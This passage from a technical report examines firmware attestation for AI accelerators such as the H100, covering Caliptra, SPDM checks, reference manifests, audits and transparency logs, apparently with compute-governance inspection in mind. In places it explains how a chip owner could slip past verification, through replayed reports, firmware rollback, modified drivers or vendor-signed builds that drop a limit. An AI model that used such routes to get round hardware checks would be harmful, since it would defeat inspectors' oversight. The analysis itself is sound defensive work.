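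The chipmaker's use of Caliptra determines which component hashes the firmware. In passive mode, the GPU's own security processor loads the firmware and submits the measurements, so a verifier must also trust that processor's design. Version 2 adds a larger Caliptra Subsystem with its own control unit, which takes over the separate security processor's work, so more of the measuring happens in a published design.

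The runtime firmware also implements the DICE Protection Environment, the interface that hands out temporary handles in place of secrets. The host chip can use it to derive a signing key that depends on the measurements the chip has submitted. In a GPU with Caliptra, the main firmware could therefore affect the key as well as the report, if the GPU's maker designs it that way. On the H100, the main firmware probably doesn't affect the key.

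Caliptra also reduces the damage from firmware bugs. For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker already controls all replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's firmware. The hardware keeps these secrets from all software, so an attacker who exploits a firmware bug can't copy them to another machine and can misuse them only while controlling the chip. An attacker who exploits a bug in an ordinary DICE layer could copy that layer's secrets.

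CHIPS Alliance's threat model covers more physical attacks than NVIDIA's documents specify. It includes attempts to disturb the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or extreme temperatures, and attempts to infer secrets from its power use, but excludes attacks that require opening the package. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against the physical attacks in its model but does not require them, so two chips with Caliptra could differ a lot in how well they resist an owner with laboratory equipment. NVIDIA's white papers exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining exactly which attacks those are, although NVIDIA lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features it added in the Turing and Ampere generations.

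### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break most of the signatures described so far by calculating the private key from the public key. An owner with access to such a computer could do this with the public identity key in a GPU's certificate, then sign any report without opening the chip or finding a bug in its firmware.

Version 2 of Caliptra adds ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology standardized to resist attacks by quantum computers. The chip has ML-DSA keys and certificates alongside its older elliptic-curve ones. To get the added protection, a verifier has to require the ML-DSA signature, because an attacker who has broken the elliptic-curve key could otherwise present only a forged elliptic-curve signature.

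The H100 uses the older kinds of signature in at least two places. Nertney describes its device identity key as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and the kernel documentation specifies a 3,072-bit RSA signature for the FMC. NVIDIA could sign future firmware with a new scheme only if the FSP can check it, and the fused identity key can't change. These limits would matter if the parties to a treaty expected to rely on the same chips for decades, though they may not matter for a GPU that a data center replaces after five years.

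### Which accelerators have Caliptra

Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to Caliptra for broad categories of chip, but those commitments don't confirm that any particular AI accelerator has shipped with it. AMD's "server chips" could mean only CPUs, for example. NVIDIA also helped found the project, but the H100 starts from NVIDIA's own FSP. A buyer can check whether a specific model uses Caliptra by asking for its certificate chain, which should contain Caliptra's IDevID, LDevID and alias certificates if it does.

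Outsiders know less about how AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, its in-house AI chips, measure their firmware. AMD's GPUs contain a security processor that loads signed firmware onto the other engines, and much of that firmware comes from the Linux driver's files, as with NVIDIA. Google designs its own Titan security chips, which check the firmware in its servers at startup. Neither fact establishes whether the company's accelerators derive a key from their own firmware. If a TPU depended on a separate security chip for its measurements, an attacker could try to deceive that chip in the same way they could try to deceive NVIDIA's external root of trust. To verify these accelerators, an inspector would need AMD and Google to disclose which firmware they measure and what goes into the signing key.

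### What an outsider can inspect

Caliptra is easier for outsiders to review than NVIDIA's products, but its openness ends at the boundary with the host chip.

| | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA BlueField-3 | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design and ROM of the root of trust | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Firmware of the root of trust | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Device's main firmware | Closed | Closed | Up to the chipmaker |
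| Firmware that affects the signing key | Partly inferred | Documented | Open |

With Caliptra, a reviewer can read the code that derives the keys and look for any path that skips a measurement. If the chipmaker uses the firmware unmodified and the build is reproducible, the reviewer can also compile it and compare the hash with the one in the chip's certificate. A hash of NVIDIA's firmware can't be traced to source code this way, so the reviewer can only confirm that the GPU runs the file NVIDIA published.

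Nertney explains that NVIDIA has encrypted its firmware since the T4 GPU so that attackers can't easily search it for vulnerabilities. The encryption also makes outside review harder, because it keeps out independent researchers who might have found and reported the same flaws.

Confidential computing mode also hides more of the chip from its owner. Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time, on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value was 7.94% in normal mode and only 0.02% in confidential mode, or 1,042 of more than four million. This helps a customer who distrusts the host, but it leaves an inspector with very little hardware state to check the attestation report against. Gu and colleagues couldn't tell what the 1,042 fields do and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

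Even if a design is fully open, an inspector still has to check the silicon. CHIPS Alliance doesn't cover how the chipmaker integrates Caliptra with the foundry's components, the physical countermeasures or the analog circuits. A chipmaker could publish the standard design and manufacture something slightly different, and the chip's certificates would look the same. An inspector could have a laboratory open a few sample chips and compare their circuits with the published design, but this would be expensive and would destroy the samples. Inspectors could do this for the H100 only if NVIDIA first gave them the design.

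## Collecting a chip's evidence and checking it

A verifier checks a GPU by having it sign a random number together with its measurements. The verifier then traces the signing key back to the chipmaker and compares the measurements with the chipmaker's published values. A verifier that skips any of these checks can pass a GPU that should have failed.

### The messages

NVIDIA's GPUs use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol for requesting certificates and measurements from a component. SPDM is maintained by DMTF, an industry group whose members include AMD, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, which published version 1.4.0 as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

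The side that asks is the requester, and the component that answers is the responder. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the messages that the company's network devices support. These are the main ones:

| Message | What the requester gets |
|---|---|
| `GET_VERSION`, `GET_CAPABILITIES`, `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS` | A protocol version, a list of features and a choice of algorithms |
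| `GET_DIGESTS` | Hashes of the device's certificate chains, so it can skip a chain it already has |
| `GET_CERTIFICATE` | The certificate chain |
| `CHALLENGE` | A signature over a nonce, which proves that the device holds the private key |
| `GET_MEASUREMENTS` | The measurements, with a signature if the requester asks for one |

A verifier should always request the signature, because the driver could fabricate an unsigned list of measurements. On an H100, the driver is the requester and the GSP is the responder, so a remote verifier sends its nonce to the driver and receives the GPU's messages only through it. An owner who controls the driver can delay or drop the messages but can't edit a signed report without invalidating the signature.

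### The checks in order

For an NVIDIA GPU, the full procedure has eight steps:

1. **Send a fresh nonce.** NVIDIA's tools expect 32 random bytes. Without a nonce, the owner could save a report while the GPU runs release B, go back to release A, and submit the saved report at every inspection.
2. **Fetch the certificate chain.** NVIDIA's checker expects exactly five certificates. Without them, the verifier can't tell whose key signed the report.
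3. **Check the chain against a root the verifier already holds.** If the verifier accepted whatever root came with the chain, the owner could create all five certificates on a laptop.
4. **Check revocation.** The GPU's own certificates can be valid until the end of 9999, so without this check a stolen key would keep working after NVIDIA had revoked it.
5. **Request the report and verify its signature and nonce.** If the verifier skips the signature, the owner can replace any hash in the report. If it skips the nonce, sending one in step 1 achieved nothing.
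6. **Fetch the manifests.** A Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) is a signed file listing the reference values for a firmware release. The verifier must check its signature too, or the owner could supply a manifest that lists the altered firmware's hashes.
7. **Compare the measurements.** Without this step, a genuine GPU passes with any firmware that it was willing to start, including firmware that got past secure boot through a bug.
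8. **Apply a decision.** If nothing depends on the result, the GPU carries on with its work after failing. In confidential computing, the user switches the GPU to a "ready" state only after it passes.

### What NVIDIA's report contains

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash, its size and the measurement format. A separate block identifies the GPU's driver and VBIOS releases. The verifier uses these identifiers to download two manifests, one for the firmware that comes with the driver and one for the VBIOS, and combines their reference values into a single list. A record can have several allowed values.

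Each manifest marks the records it covers as active. If both manifests mark the same record as active, NVIDIA's checker reports a conflict. If neither does, the verifier has no reference value for that record. An inspector should find out how many of the 64 records are active before assuming that a pass applies to the whole GPU. Finding out what each record covers is harder, because the manifests give the records generic names such as "Measurement_9".

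A verifier can also ignore records deliberately. *EnclaveX* (2026) combined a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 and used an open-source verifier that didn't fully support the H200's measurements. The researchers skipped the unknown records and checked the rest. That was enough to measure how long attestation takes, but a compliance check that skipped the same records could miss a change in what they cover.

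A pass shows that the GPU runs a genuine NVIDIA release, but not necessarily the required one, because the verifier downloads the manifest for whichever release the report identifies. If an owner goes back from the required release B to release A, the report identifies A, and every measurement matches A's manifest. The inspector therefore needs an additional rule in step 8 that rejects any version except B.

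NVIDIA's results include the information needed for such a rule. Intel (2026) gives a sample result for a Blackwell GPU with driver version 590.48.01 and VBIOS version 97.00.D9.00.35. The sample also includes a unique device identifier, which an inspector can look up in the owner's list of declared GPUs, and fields for whether debugging is disabled and secure boot is on. The architecture check in the sample is true, so NVIDIA's service accepts Blackwell despite the outdated list mentioned in the previous section.

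### A verifier that ignored the nonce

Step 5 is easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows the attestation architecture of RFC 9334. He used an emulated TPM and provisioned the verifier with the TPM's public key and a reference value.

Veraison accepted a good quote. It rejected a quote whose measured content had changed and one with a single wrong byte in its signature. But it also accepted a valid quote from an earlier session, because the code checked the signature and the register values and never compared the quote's nonce with the one it had sent. The returned result contained a nonce, which hid the omission from anyone who read only the result.

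Sokolov found the same gap in the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme, but the three schemes he examined for other hardware did check freshness. His fix changes one line to pass the quote's nonce to the policy and adds a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With the fix, the same quote passed in its own session and failed when he replayed it in a new one.

NVIDIA's results also include the nonce and a separate field that records whether the GPU's report matched it. A relying party should confirm that the nonce is the one it chose and that the match field is true. Anyone who depends on a verifier can test it with inputs it should reject, such as yesterday's report, a report with one changed byte, and a manifest for the wrong release.

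### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

The user can run the checks on their own computer or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes NRAS as a cloud system that runs in an attested enclave and returns the result in a signed token.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | The user | NVIDIA |
| What NVIDIA still supplies | Manifests and revocation status | The whole check |
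| Form of the result | Output from the user's own software | A token signed by NVIDIA |
| If NRAS is down | Works if the manifests and revocation data are available | No token |
| What NVIDIA learns | At least which certificates it is asked about, unless the user has cached their status | The user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity |

A local verifier lets the user control the policy but still depends on NVIDIA. Intel's local verifier, for example, gets both its manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA.

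With the remote service, an outage can look like an attestation problem. Intel warns that its service returns an error and no token if NRAS is slow or unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. It recommends retrying. Customers who don't supply an NVIDIA access key get no availability guarantee, and NVIDIA may limit how many requests they make. A request covers at most eight GPUs, so checking 100,000 GPUs takes at least 12,500 requests.

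NVIDIA can also change the criteria for passing, so a GPU that once passed could later fail with the same firmware. NVIDIA marks the manifests of pre-release drivers by putting their certificates on hold. According to its *Releases*, GPUs with such drivers used to pass, but since December 5, 2024 they pass only if the client explicitly allows them. A regulator that relied on NRAS would have to follow these changes or keep its own policy.

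An inspector who distrusts the owner shouldn't accept a local verifier's result from the owner's machine, because the owner could change the verifier to always report success. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool the inspector can use instead, which collects the evidence and checks it in separate steps. The inspector sends a nonce, the owner collects the GPU's evidence into a file, and the inspector checks the file on a different computer. An NRAS token also works, since the owner can't forge NVIDIA's signature, but the inspector has to trust NVIDIA's judgment as well as its certificates.

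### What researchers have proved about SPDM

A protocol can be insecure even if nobody can forge its signatures, because an attacker might reorder messages or combine parts of two exchanges. To look for such attacks, researchers write a mathematical model of the protocol and use a program to search for message sequences that break it, or to prove that none exist.

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), Cremers, Dax and Naska analyzed version 1.2 of the protocol. SPDM takes many of its ideas from TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures websites, but they couldn't simply reuse the TLS proofs because SPDM tracks its messages differently. They modeled SPDM's modes separately, covering attestation and the two ways to set up an encrypted session, with certificates or with a secret that both sides already share.

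In a later paper, the same researchers modeled the modes together and found a critical flaw. An attacker could start a session in the certificate mode and finish it with a message from the shared-secret mode. The device would then treat the attacker as authenticated, even without an accepted certificate or the shared secret. The attack worked against SPDM's reference implementation, and DMTF registered the flaw as a vulnerability with a severity of 9 out of 10. The researchers proposed a fix, which DMTF adopted, and proved the main security properties of the corrected protocol, including that it prevents attacks of this kind.

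The flaw affects who can open a session with a device. It doesn't reveal the key that signs measurements, so it would not have let an owner forge a GPU's report. The network devices mentioned earlier are probably not exposed, since NVIDIA lists no session features for them. But they use SPDM 1.1, so the proofs for version 1.2 don't apply to them directly. The proofs also assume that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the device's code follows the specification. They would not have revealed a mistake like Veraison's, where the program failed to check the nonce that the protocol supplied.

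### Reading a failed check

A failed attestation may have nothing to do with altered firmware, so the verifier should record which check failed. The current version of NVIDIA's results has separate fields for many checks that older versions combined. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests a cause and a response for each type of failure:

| What failed | Possible causes | NVIDIA's advice |
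|---|---|---|
| Nonce | None given | Try again, perhaps with another driver version |
| Report signature | Corruption, tampering or a bug in the device | Get a new report, and contact NVIDIA if it fails again |
| GPU certificate revocation | NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the chain | Stop using the device or software and replace it |
| Manifest download | A missing file or a network problem | Check the connection |
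| Measurements | Developer mode, or an unsupported driver or VBIOS | Start in production mode with supported versions; if it still fails, replace the system |

When NRAS runs into an error, it returns an error code and an empty result. A verifier needs to treat this as a third outcome, neither pass nor fail. If an empty result counted as a pass, an owner could get any GPU approved by disrupting the connection. Counting it as a fail would mean that every GPU fails during an NVIDIA outage. An inspector could allow retries until a deadline, after which a missing result has the same consequences as a failure.

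### The mismatch at index 9

A measurement mismatch is the failure that most resembles tampering, but it can have an innocent cause. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, issue 132 by lripoll96 in NVIDIA's public attestation software repository, nvtrust, describes H100s on Google Cloud attached to confidential virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. The GPUs kept failing attestation after reboots, always at measurement index 9, whether the user or Google had triggered the reboot. Only a full stop and start of the virtual machine fixed the problem.

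Google Cloud lists the mismatch as a known issue but doesn't give a cause. It recommends the same full stop and start, warns that rebooting from inside the virtual machine doesn't help, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

One possible explanation is that a reboot restarts the operating system without fully resetting the GPU. The toy register from the earlier sections shows how this could produce a mismatch. After the measurement 45, it holds 765. If the register isn't cleared and the GPU measures the same firmware again, it ends at $(31 \times 765 + 17 \times 45) \bmod 997 = 552$, which doesn't match the reference value. This is only a guess, and a setting left over from before the reboot could have a similar effect.

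The recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPU that passed might not be the one that failed. The user had rented spot instances, which Google can reclaim at any time, and a virtual machine that stops and starts again may get a different physical GPU. Comparing the device identifiers in the two reports would show whether they came from the same GPU.

Comparing the mismatched values across GPUs would also help. If many GPUs report the same unexpected hash after a reboot, a shared bug is more likely than separate acts of tampering. The first version of NVIDIA's remote results could list each mismatched record with its actual and expected values, but NVIDIA's lists of fields for later versions don't include these. A verifier may have to save the raw report and compare the values itself.

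The safer workaround is to require a full stop and start, check that the device identifier is the same, and rerun the attestation with a new nonce. Telling the verifier to ignore index 9 would be a poor workaround, because whatever firmware or setting that record covers could then change unnoticed, and an owner who had read the public issue would know which record the inspector ignores.

A retest can also identify some other false alarms. When a GPU with an outdated driver fails because of the memory repairs described in the previous section, NVIDIA suggests pointing security teams to its advisory. An inspector can check that explanation from an owner by retesting the GPU with a newer driver. If it passes, the explanation is probably right, but if it still fails, the repair doesn't account for the mismatch.

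### The modified driver that passed

Verification can also pass after a change that apparently should have made it fail. In the forum case from the previous section, a GPU passed with a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. The developer had expected the driver manifest to contain hashes of the kernel modules, but the "driver" measurements cover only GPU firmware.

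All the checks worked as designed. The GPU can measure what it receives but can't inspect the host's memory, so the modified module appeared in none of the 64 records. The version check didn't detect the modification either, because someone can edit a module's code without changing its version number.

The modified module couldn't have forged the GPU's report because it doesn't have the signing key, but it could have exposed the customer's data. The driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU. In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer concluded that those keys stay confidential only if something else checks the module. For the CPU-side check described earlier, the developer suggested Linux features that measure files or detect changes to a disk.

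Google Cloud recommends turning on secure boot for the virtual machine so that it loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. This protects a customer who configures their own machine, but an inspector would also need evidence that the owner had left secure boot on. The GPU's result doesn't provide that evidence, because its secure boot field describes the GPU, not the host. Intel offers a combined check that collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and returns both results in one token. The check's policy can require an approved virtual machine as well as approved GPU firmware.

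### The cost of false alarms

Even a small rate of false failures can bury the real ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, of which 5 have altered firmware. Attestation catches all 5 but also wrongly fails 0.1% of the others. The 99,995 unaltered GPUs produce about 100 false alarms, so the company gets about 105 alarms in total. The share that are real is

$$\frac{5}{5 + 0.001 \times 99{,}995} \approx 4.8\%$$

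The 0.1% rate is illustrative, not measured. The table shows how the result changes with this rate and the number of altered GPUs, again assuming that attestation catches all of them.

| Altered GPUs | False failure rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 91% |

If only 5 GPUs are altered, the false failure rate must fall to about 1 in 20,000 before half the alarms are real. False alarms matter much less if an owner alters a large share of the GPUs.

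The Trusted Computing Group stressed reliability in its 2026 article on AI hardware. It warned that one bad attestation signal can cause machines worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that a verifier's decision may determine whether an operator scraps them. The group wants nearly all attestation failures to reflect real problems, because only then can an operator justify discarding hardware that fails. If only 4.8% of the GPUs that failed had been altered, following NVIDIA's advice to replace a system after a persistent mismatch would mean replacing about 20 good GPUs for each altered one.

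False alarms also stop work. The Trusted Computing Group notes that large AI supercomputers need almost every component to be running. If a job needs 1,000 GPUs to pass, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false failure, the chance that they all pass is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Operators who faced those odds each time they started a job would be tempted to ignore failures or turn off the check.

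If the false failures are random, retesting the 100 GPUs that failed wrongly should produce only about 0.1 repeat failures, so nearly all the remaining alarms would be real. Retesting doesn't help when the cause is persistent. A GPU with repaired memory fails every time until someone updates its driver, and the index 9 mismatch remains after further reboots.

Retesting is also riskier if the owner is the adversary, because the owner can restore the approved firmware before the second check. That check could then clear the 5 real alarms along with the random ones. An inspector should therefore keep the first report even if the GPU later passes, because the report's signature still proves which measurements the GPU returned when it failed.

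## Deciding which firmware counts as authorized

A matching hash shows which firmware a chip has but not what that firmware does, so someone has to decide which hashes to accept and on what grounds. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a government that forces a cloud provider to deploy compromised builds. Every machine would match its reference value, because the reference value would be the hash of the compromised build.

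### Where reference values come from

NVIDIA produces a GPU's reference values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, then signs those values and hosts them on its RIM service, a public file server. According to NVIDIA, the GPU manifests cover firmware, fixed hardware configuration, the hardware's state after initialization and some runtime settings. A verifier requests a manifest by an identifier such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, which combines the component type, chip and release.

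NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows part of a manifest for a Blackwell GPU. The manifest is an XML file that pairs each of the generic names from the previous section with a 48-byte hash, so nobody can tell from the file whether a hash covers firmware or a fuse setting.

For its network devices, NVIDIA uses a more compact format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still standardizing. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists manifests for four product lines, all written to draft 06 of the standard. The IETF had reached draft 12 by November 2026. That draft, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), lets distributors and device owners, as well as manufacturers, supply reference values. It also allows several parties to sign one manifest,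 so an auditor could add its signature to the chipmaker's. NVIDIA currently supplies the values for its network devices itself.

### One manifest entry, field by field

In April 2025, contributors to an IETF wiki downloaded and decoded the manifest for one firmware release of the ConnectX-7, a network adapter that uses DICE. The manifest lists five measurements. The table shows the fourth and the fields that identify the product.

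| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | NVIDIA | Who signed the manifest |
| Manifest identifier | `ConnectX-7_28.39.4082` | The product and the firmware release |
| Tag identifier | `15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082` | Numbers that identify the card model, then the release again |
| Vendor | NVIDIA | Who made the measured component |
| Key | 4 | Which measurement in the card's report to compare |
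| Digest | SHA-512, `52cf172eb02d…` | The hash algorithm and the expected 64-byte hash |

A reader has to look in a separate document to find out what measurement 4 covers. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists it as "Runtime Code", while NVIDIA's older *Reference Integrity Manifest* lists it as third-level boot firmware. The discrepancy is more serious for measurement 5, which the first document lists as a "hashes manifest" and the second as fourth-level boot firmware.

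If a card reports the same 64 bytes for measurement 4, the verifier can conclude that the card loaded the runtime code from release 28.39.4082. The entry has no field for what that code does or who has reviewed it.

The newer ConnectX-8 has a longer list, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* shows three ways to misread it:

- The adapter's firmware and its configuration have separate hashes. A verifier that approves only the firmware hash, at index 11, could miss a limit that someone had turned off in the configuration.
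- Index 14 changed meaning. In version 1.1.0 of the list it was a reserved field with every bit set. Since version 1.2.0 it has shown whether anyone has used a debug token since the last reset, and the expected value has every bit clear. The verifier therefore has to read the list's version, at index 1, first.
- The report includes the oldest security version that the card will accept, but the manifest has no reference value for it. A verifier that cares about old releases needs its own rule.

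### Four approval policies

A verifier can choose how much to require before it accepts a release. Each policy in the table adds to the one above it.

| Policy | What it catches | What it costs | Who sees proprietary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything the vendor signs | Firmware from anyone without the vendor's signing key | Almost nothing | The vendor |
| Keep a shorter approved list | Vendor releases that the verifier has not approved | A decision on each release, and slower updates | The vendor |
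| Require an independent audit | Flaws and unwanted changes that the auditor finds | Expert time for each release | The vendor and the auditor |
| Require source code and a reproducible build | Code in the firmware that is missing from the reviewed source | A repeatable build process and people to read the code | The vendor and the inspector, or everyone |

**Accepting everything the vendor signs** suits a cloud company that worries about intruders and trusts its chipmaker. It works much less well for an inspector, because the owner can choose any of the vendor's releases.

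**An approved list** takes that choice away from the owner. The list should contain hashes instead of version numbers, since a vendor could sign two different builds with the same number. The inspector should also save a copy of each approved manifest in case the vendor later replaces it. CoRIM includes a suitable format, a signed list of the entries that a verifier should currently treat as active.

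The inspector still needs a reason to put a release on the list. An inspector without access to the code could install the release on a test GPU and try to exceed the limit. This test would reveal a missing limit, but probably not a secret command that can switch the limit off.

Approval also takes time. If the new release fixes a security hole, every GPU that waits for approval keeps the hole.

### Independent audits

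In 2023 the Open Compute Project, with Microsoft and Google, introduced S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a firmware review program in which one audit can serve every customer. Cloud providers had been hiring their own auditors to examine the same devices, and each audit usually reassured only the provider that had arranged it (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*).

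The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the process:

1. The vendor selects an approved reviewer, and the two agree on the scope.
2. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, which describes the expected attackers and what the device has to protect, or writes one if none exists.
3. The reviewer reads the source code of the ROM and the replaceable firmware, including the parts that implement DICE and SPDM.
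4. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
5. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, usually confidential, and signs a short one for publication.

The short report identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. A verifier could therefore look up a chip's measurement and accept it only if a reviewer has signed a report for it. Someone must first check that the hash in the report and the chip's measurement cover the same thing. A hash of the whole firmware file, for instance, won't match a measurement of one component inside it. The reviewer should also build the firmware from the source or watch the vendor do so, because otherwise the vendor could show the reviewer one program and ship another.

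Every production release needs a review, but reviews after the first take less work. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), who work for NCC Group, an approved reviewer, explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that the vendor supplies the differences from the last reviewed release and the reviewer concentrates on what is new.

An inspector shouldn't treat a published S.A.F.E. report as a certificate of safety. The review has no pass or fail, and a report can list open vulnerabilities. The vendor may also withhold findings that need a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The Open Compute Project bars reviewers that are controlled by the audited company or affiliated with firms that sell exploits, but the vendor picks the reviewer and decides whether anything is published. The reviewer's main leverage is refusing to issue a short report if the vendor withheld too much information.

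The program has covered some relevant hardware. Bryankel reported in 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short report, for its MI300X GPUs. NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023. The full 71-page report and the short report on Caliptra's ROM and firmware are both public.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-center devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that S.A.F.E. reviewers can now check a device against these requirements as well as look for flaws. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) makes a S.A.F.E. review and a published short report mandatory but lets customers decide case by case whether to accept a device with known vulnerabilities. None of the requirements covers limits that a regulator might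 want on how a chip is used.

Hummel also prefers devices that check two signatures, the vendor's and the customer's, before running any firmware. This would build the approved list into secure boot. If an inspector distrusts the owner, the second signature would have to come from the inspector or another party that the owner doesn't control.

### Source code and reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. An inspector with the source can then compile it independently and compare its hash with the chip's measurement. If they match, the chip is running the program the inspector has read. This check fills the gap in an audit where the reviewer never confirmed that the shipped firmware matched the source.

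Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers can insert details such as the date or a folder name. The vendor has to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool. NVIDIA also encrypts its GPU firmware, so the hash depends on whether the GPU computes it before or after decryption.

The larger obstacle is that the vendor has to show its code to someone. If the code is published, as with Caliptra, anyone can check the build. A vendor that won't publish its code could let inspectors read and compile it on the vendor's premises, on computers the inspectors have checked, but then only the people present could vouch for the result.

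Even large customers have had trouble getting source code from their suppliers. Google had bought security chips from vendors that gave it little or no access to the source. By 2014 it had concluded that it could get more assurance only by developing its own chip.

A matching build doesn't mean that the program is harmless. Someone still has to read and understand the source, and even then a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

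### Transparency logs

All four policies have trouble with a vendor that treats one customer differently. The vendor could sign a build without the limit, give it to that customer alone, and sign a manifest for it. A verifier that accepts everything the vendor signs would accept this build. An approved list would reject it, but nobody else would find out that it existed.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The vendor enters the hash of every release, and verifiers refuse firmware that isn't in the log. If the vendor leaves out a special build, any GPU running it fails attestation. If the vendor logs the build, everyone who watches the log can see an extra release and ask what it is for.

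Mozilla's *Security/Binary Transparency* describes the same idea for the Firefox browser. Users can check that they received the same copy as everyone else, even if someone has coerced Mozilla into making a special one. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes the log Google runs for the factory software of its phones.

The log works by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left. The toy function from the earlier sections, $f(a, b) = (31a + 17b) \bmod 997$, can again stand in for the hash. Suppose the log has four releases with the measurements 45, 200, 300 and 400:

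$$f(45, 200) = 807 \qquad f(300, 400) = 148 \qquad f(807, 148) = 614$$

The operator signs the final value, 614, called a checkpoint. To prove that release 300 is in the log, the owner gives the inspector the numbers 400 and 807. The inspector computes $f(300, 400) = 148$ and $f(807, 148) = 614$, which matches the checkpoint. For a special build with the measurement 301, the same steps give 144, so the proof fails. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other numbers that would make the proof succeed. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 20 hashes for a million releases.

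A dishonest operator could show the public one log and the inspector another that includes the special build. Independent witnesses make this difficult. *Transparency* describes one such witness, a device called the ArmoredWitness, which countersigns each new checkpoint after checking that it only adds to the earlier ones. If the inspector accepts only countersigned checkpoints, the operator would have to get the witnesses to sign two conflicting versions of the log.

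NVIDIA's RIM service is public, but clients can't tell from its list of manifests whether NVIDIA has removed an entry or sent someone else a different list. A request for the list returns only identifiers, a date and a request number. S.O.L.I.D. describes a signing log as preferable but doesn't require it.

Logs can also reveal that a signing key has been stolen, because the thief has to log the malicious firmware before verifiers will accept it. In a demonstration by Google, a monitoring program detects a new entry soon after the vendor submits it, and the vendor can check whether it made that build.

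But a log doesn't show that anyone has read the code. The entry for a harmful release looks just like the entry for a harmless one, and if the vendor gives the harmful release to all its customers, no entry will stand out. The log keeps a permanent record of what the vendor released, which helps an investigator later. It can also let outsiders test the releases. For example, transparency.dev suggests having third parties rebuild each logged release and report any result that differs.

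### A release that removes a limit

Suppose an inspector relies on firmware release B to limit how a GPU is used. The vendor then publishes release C with a valid signature, a manifest and a higher version number. The release notes mention a security fix but not that C also removes the limit. The vendor may have removed it by mistake, as happened with the RTX 3060 driver in 2021, or as a favor to customers. The owner installs C, and the inspector then requests a report. The certificates, signature and nonce are all valid, and every measurement matches the manifest for C.

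| Policy | Result on Wednesday | When the inspector learns that the limit is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything the vendor signs | Pass | Never from attestation |
| Approved list | Fail, because C is not on the list | When someone tests the limit on C, if anyone does |
| Independent audit | Fail, because C has no audit report | When the auditor compares C with B, if the limit is in scope |
| Source code and reproducible build | Fail, because nobody has approved the source of C | When someone reads the changes since B |

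The last three policies reject C on Wednesday only because it is new, so they would also have rejected a harmless update. The inspector still doesn't know about the limit. If the inspector sees a security fix in the release notes and adds C to the approved list, the GPU will pass from then on.

An audit could miss the change too. Removing a usage limit doesn't create a vulnerability in the usual sense, and a reviewer focused on added features might not look for a deleted one. The inspector can reduce this risk by having the limit written into the threat model as something the firmware must enforce. The reviewer should also compare the two versions of the source directly instead of relying on the vendor's summary.

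A reviewer with the source code may easily spot the removal if C deletes the check. It is much harder to find if the check is still there but a change elsewhere stops it from running. The reproducible build would match in both cases.

A transparency log wouldn't stop C, because the vendor released C openly. If the vendor had made C for this owner alone, people watching the log could have noticed the extra entry on Monday, before the owner installed C.

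In the meantime, the owner can reasonably argue that going back to B would reopen the security hole. The inspector could ask the vendor for a release that has both the fix and the limit, or approve C temporarily. CoRIM manifests can include a validity period, so the inspector could sign one for C that expires after 30 days unless the review is finished. The GPU may then run without the limit for up to 30 days.

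## Updating firmware without losing identity or accepting old versions

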